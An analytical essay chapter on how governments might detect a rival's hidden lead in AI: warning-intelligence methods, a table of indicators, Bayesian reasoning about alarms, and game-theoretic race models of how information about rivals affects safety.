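A laboratory that kept a new method secret would still have to employ people, run computers and eventually use what it had made. Warning analysts therefore list the ways a rival could get ahead, work out what visible signs each would produce, and watch for those signs, much as Inlow did with Soviet missile sites in 1960.

### Working backwards from a leap

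In the autumn of 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, asked the US National Academies for help with warnings of technological surprise. The resulting National Research Council report, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), said that anyone can list technologies that will matter to armies, but that it is much harder to say which would change the balance in an enemy's hands. A panel that advised the CIA in 2001 had produced one such list. It put image understanding in the top tier for the years to 2015, which was a good choice, and hypersonic aircraft in the lowest. An analyst could not have worked out from either ranking what to look for, or in which country.

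The National Research Council committee proposed these steps instead:

1. Ask which American capabilities the armed forces depend on most.
2. Take the rival's side, and ask which new technologies could threaten those capabilities and what signs the rival would give off while adopting them.
3. Judge how hard each technology is to obtain, how far the rival has got with it and how much harm it would do.
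4. Rank the threats, because no agency can watch everything.
5. Send requests to the people who collect intelligence, in words that a non-specialist can follow.

The committee described the rival's progress in weather-forecasting terms borrowed from the DIA. At "Futures", analysts have thought of a threat but seen no sign of it. At "Watch", they monitor publications for breakthroughs. At "Warning", they have signs of a prototype, and at "Alert", a known adversary has a working capability. The committee liked this scale because it avoids predicted dates, which the committee called "almost invariably inaccurate". The scale might have helped in 1949, when American analysts had signs of a Soviet plutonium plant but were still defending a forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

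The committee also saw that American analysts, used to being ahead, mostly looked for foreigners who were catching up. They would have to search in different places to notice a foreigner who had gone first. The committee also worried that an overly strict procedure would create "a new set of blinders". Its own procedure has this problem because it begins with military strengths. Analysts following it would consider Estmark's trade-learning robot only if somebody had already seen what an army could do with it.

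The signs of a hidden lead would depend heavily on how it was achieved. A secret training run using familiar methods would show up in chip and electricity use, and perhaps in suddenly worse service for customers. If a new method needed few chips, the visible sign would be the behavior of its inventors, who might publish a promising result on a small model and then stop publishing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that American physicists published openly on nuclear fission until about 1940 and then began to conceal their results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading physicists' names had disappeared from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported much the same.

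### Who keeps watch

A list of indicators soon goes out of date. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommended a system that would gather evidence continuously, revise its forecasts and keep the old ones for checking. It said forecasting should aim to reduce surprise, since nobody can reliably predict the future. It warned that methods that extrapolate from the past favour gradual change, and that forecasters consult too many established experts and too few young researchers or people who work in other languages. It also called for tools to find weak signals, which are early signs that become convincing only in combination.

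The advice is sensible, but neither committee had much evidence that it works. The Pentagon had already paid for one persistent system, X2, which by 2010 had not produced enough data for the National Research Council to analyse usefully. Nobody had compared such a system with a few well-read specialists.

Around the same time IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called FUSE to automate part of the search. Its software searched the full text of scientific papers and patents, in English and Chinese, for ideas that were gaining attention, so that analysts could learn of a field while it was still small. This method suits a rival that publishes, but to detect one that has stopped publishing, the software would have to look for topics and authors that disappear. Dewey Murdick, who ran FUSE, later helped frame the 2022 study in which Hannas and colleagues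 proposed a "watchboard" for Chinese AI, which they said the United States lacked.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan asks the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and two White House offices to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also asks the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American and rival security forces have adopted AI. CAISI publishes some of its findings, but outsiders cannot tell how well the rest of this monitoring works.

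Reading documents at least takes less work than it used to. In 2010 the committee left the interpretation of ordinary language to people because computers were bad at it. McFaul and colleagues have since used a language model to sort thousands of PLA notices.

### Signs worth watching

| Indicator | Leap it would show | Innocent explanation | How easily a rival could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers stop publishing | A new method that its inventors are keeping secret | They joined a company or became managers | Fairly easily, by publishing minor papers |
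| Chips or electricity that no known customer accounts for | A large training run by familiar methods | A busy chatbot service, or stockpiling before new controls | Buildings with difficulty, their purpose easily |
| A laboratory hires unexpected specialists, or hires under false names | A new line of research | Expansion into another business | Easily for ten people, with difficulty for hundreds |
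| A developer delays a release | A strong model held back | Too few chips, a failed training run or new rules | The delay with difficulty, the reason easily |
| A small model does better than its known training explains | A larger hidden model that taught it | Better data, or distillation from a foreign model | Easily, by weakening the small model |
| A developer improves faster than its chips and staff explain | AI that does much of the research | A single lucky discovery | Easily, by releasing less |
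| Break-ins or lost secrets that nobody can explain | AI that finds software flaws or breaks ciphers | Skilled human hackers, or a traitor | Easily, by attacking rarely |
| Scientific results with no visible groundwork | AI that makes discoveries | A good team that works quietly | Easily, by not publishing |
| A government hurriedly replaces its own ciphers | Knowledge of how to break the old ones | Routine modernisation, or another country's warning | With difficulty, because many offices take part |
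| Robots take over new jobs in ordinary workplaces | A lead in embodied AI | Remote human operators, or a staged display | With difficulty, once they are common |
| An insider describes a secret programme | Any of these | Exaggeration, or a deliberate plant | With difficulty, if many people know |

Nobody has measured how often these signs accompany a real leap, so the last column is a judgement. Several have probably already given false alarms. Z.ai's failure to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 could have meant that it was holding back a strong model, but people close to the company blamed chips and distillation. The attacks on South Korean banks that autumn could have been a sign of a secret cyber model, but the tools the attacker reportedly used were freely available.

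A rival has to prepare, but much of the preparation looks like ordinary business. Using a lead is more revealing, but a rival can put it off. For example, an army that can read another's messages may let a minor attack succeed rather than show what it knows. A change in a government's own ciphers is an unusually good indicator, because a government that finds a weakness in them has a strong reason to protect itself and can't do so without telling thousands of people to change their systems.

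### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose an analyst in Norland thinks there is a 5% chance that Estmark has a hidden lead. She watches an indicator that fires in 70% of cases where a rival really has one and in 10% of cases where it does not. In 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a hidden lead and 950 don't:

| | Indicator fires | Indicator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden lead (50) | 35 | 15 |
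| No hidden lead (950) | 95 | 855 |

In 1,000 cases, the indicator fires 130 times, and 35 of those alarms are real, so an alarm raises the estimated probability of a hidden lead from 5% to 27%. It stays silent 870 times and misses a lead in 15 of them, so silence lowers the probability to 1.7%. Because real leads are rare, even a good indicator is wrong most of the times it fires.

A weaker indicator might go off in only 20% of cases where a hidden lead exists, and in 10% of cases where none does. An alarm would then raise her estimate from 5% to just under 10%, while no alarm would lower it only to 4.5%. A year without alarms should therefore reassure her only if a hidden lead would probably have set one off.

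The answers depend heavily on the first estimate, which famous historical surprises cannot supply:

| Estimate beforehand | After the good indicator fires | After it stays silent | After the weak one stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 27% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 64% | 8% | 18% |

Two analysts who initially put the probability of a hidden lead at 1% and 20% can see the same warning sign, reason correctly and still disagree about whether a hidden lead is likely.

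An indicator can also detect one kind of leap well and another poorly. Suppose the 5% is split equally between a huge secret training run and a small new method. A search for unexplained electricity use might detect 70% of the huge runs and 20% of the small methods, with false alarms 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a huge run falls from 2.5% to 0.8%, while the chance of a small method falls only to 2.3%. Nearly three quarters of the remaining probability is then for the new method, so the analyst would do better to read researchers' résumés than to buy more satellite pictures.

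These percentages change once a rival knows what the analyst is watching. If Estmark learns to suppress the good indicator, that indicator may fire in 20% of real cases instead of 70%, while innocent companies set it off as often as before. The need to keep indicators secret conflicts with the 2010 committee's wish for an open system that anyone can contribute to. Signs that are hard to suppress, such as power stations and a change of ciphers, lose the least value when made public.

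### Why ten alarms may be worth one

Indicators are easier to combine using odds, as CAISI does with test scores. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The good indicator is seven times as likely to fire when there is a hidden lead than when there is not, so an alarm multiplies the odds by seven, giving 7 to 19. A second alarm of the same quality would multiply them by seven again, giving 49 to 19, or a 72% chance.

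That second multiplication is valid only if the two indicators go wrong for separate reasons. Epoch AI estimated both the power and the chips at Huawei's Horinger site from the same cooling equipment, so an analyst who treated "unexplained power" and "unexplained chips" there as two alarms would be counting the same evidence twice. If the second alarm always follows the first, her estimate should stay at 27%. If it follows the first in 90% of real cases and 80% of false alarms, she can raise her estimate only to 29%.

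Five newspaper reports that quote the same anonymous official amount to one source. Separate arguments can also depend on a single assumption, even when they share no document. In 1947 American analysts had several reasons to think the Soviet bomb was far off, but many of those reasons depended on a belief that the Soviet Union had little uranium.

Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms. If an agency watches ten independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and reports every alarm, it will report at least one in 65% of cases where there is no hidden lead.

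Grouping indicators by the leap they would show makes it easier to see when several signs support the same conclusion. Suppose three independent signs of a secret training run each detect 70% of real runs and give a false alarm in 10% of other cases. An alarm that requires at least two of the three would detect 78% of real runs and give a false alarm in under 3% of other cases. If such a run had a 5% chance beforehand, the alarm would raise it to 60%. Two signs from unrelated rows of the table, such as a delayed release at one company and a university roboticist who stops publishing, would deserve much less attention.

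### The cost of each mistake

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If missing a real lead would cost M and reacting to a false one would cost F, it should act when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

If missing a lead is ten times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of a hidden lead exceeds 9%, so an alarm that leaves the probability at 27% is enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the same alarm is not enough. The alarm can therefore justify a new test or faster software repairs, which are useful anyway, but not drastic action.

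Missing a rival's lead could be very harmful. For example, a government that didn't know a rival could read its messages would keep sending them.

False alarms do a different kind of damage. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four when it found in 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary, and over 1,000 by 1965. The mistaken estimates can't explain the whole build-up, since most of it came after the correction. The atomic bomb is a clearer example. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, but said afterwards that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

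With AI, fear of a rival is most likely to harm safety work. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how officials and companies use this fear to argue that their country must do without safeguards. Abiri replies that leads are too brief to justify giving them up, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The lags measured in months also support this point. The argument would be weaker if the leader's AI began to speed up its own research, because a brief lead might then grow.

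Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also worry about war. Because AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, two governments could each believe that they would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They think such an attack is unlikely while the rival has nuclear weapons and most politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, but less unlikely in a crisis. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American false alarm could help to start one.

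### When knowing the rival's position adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which better information can make a disaster more likely.

In the version with two teams, each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

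This example sets e = 1 and μ = 2, and each team chooses its best reply to the other. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because reducing safety would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level s at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

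If both capabilities are public, everything depends on the gap, Δ. To win, the weaker team has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, which gives it a success worth s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It is tempted to cut corners whenever s is more than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. The chances of disaster are then:

| What the teams know | Close race (1.5 and 1.4) | One-sided race (1.8 and 0.3) | Average over all pairs |
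|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% | 42% |

Public information makes the one-sided race completely safe and the close race terrifying. On average, with these values, it does more harm than good.

When teams are less hostile, the order can change. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was never worse than the other two cases, but a government can hardly avoid knowing what its own laboratories can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Neither row represents successful spying, where one side knows both positions and the other doesn't realise it.

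The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once, and they can't make agreements or respond to each other as the race goes on. Safety always slows a team down, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and the only disaster is an accident that hurts everyone equally.

### When better information helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that a tiny lead always wins. In their model, the team with the higher score probably wins, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how probably:

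chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead in score)), where e is the usual constant of about 2.718.

In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. Knowing each other's positions therefore increases the danger mainly in races where a modest lead is usually enough to win.

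It is hard to say which kind of race AI is. Several companies now overtake one another every few months and none has won outright, which suggests low decisiveness. If automated research let a small lead compound, decisiveness could become very high. Governments would then have the most reason both to want information about a rival and to fear what they would do with it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races, but they chose the races for that purpose, so these do not test it. They treat Sputnik as a public demonstration that started a close and dangerous race. This fits what followed the launch, but their statement that it surprised American policymakers fits poorly with the forecasts Eisenhower had received. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.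 A large gap may still not be reassuring, because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would both prefer to advance no faster than safety research does, but can see only what the other has deployed. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races undetected for six months gains three months' worth of progress. The longer the delay before detection, the more tempting it is to cheat. When the danger is small, firms race however short the delay, and when it is large enough, they hold back however long the delay. In between, they hold back only if the delay is short. Keeping models unreleased for a long time is therefore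 a problem even if neither side is hiding a breakthrough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has each firm decide when to stop racing for good. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each would rather wait for the other to stop first. Even faster news solves the problem. A little transparency may therefore be worse than none, which is a problem for diplomats who hope to build trust in small steps.

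The best argument for information is that a government without it will still form an estimate of its rival, and that estimate may be bad. In the one-sided race above, the leader is at 1.8 and the follower at 0.3, and there is no risk of disaster if both know this. Suppose a false alarm convinces the leader that the follower is at 1.7. If the leader acts as the model predicts for a gap of 0.1, it cuts its safety to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. Accurate information can prevent this needless risk, though it can't prevent panic in a race that really is close.

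Some proposals would offer such reassurance deliberately. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from AGI would no longer feel pressed to deploy first and could wait for safety work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project that would instead reassure adversaries, by opening itself to monitoring, that it had no secret data centres or training runs.

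Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both sides to keep paying for it. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the amount of monitoring needed grows over time, and it starts higher when the rivals are nearly equal. Voluntary cooperation ends once monitoring costs one country more than that country gains from the agreement. Inspectors could check large data centres far more easily than they could rule out that someone had a better idea and a few hundred chips to test it on.
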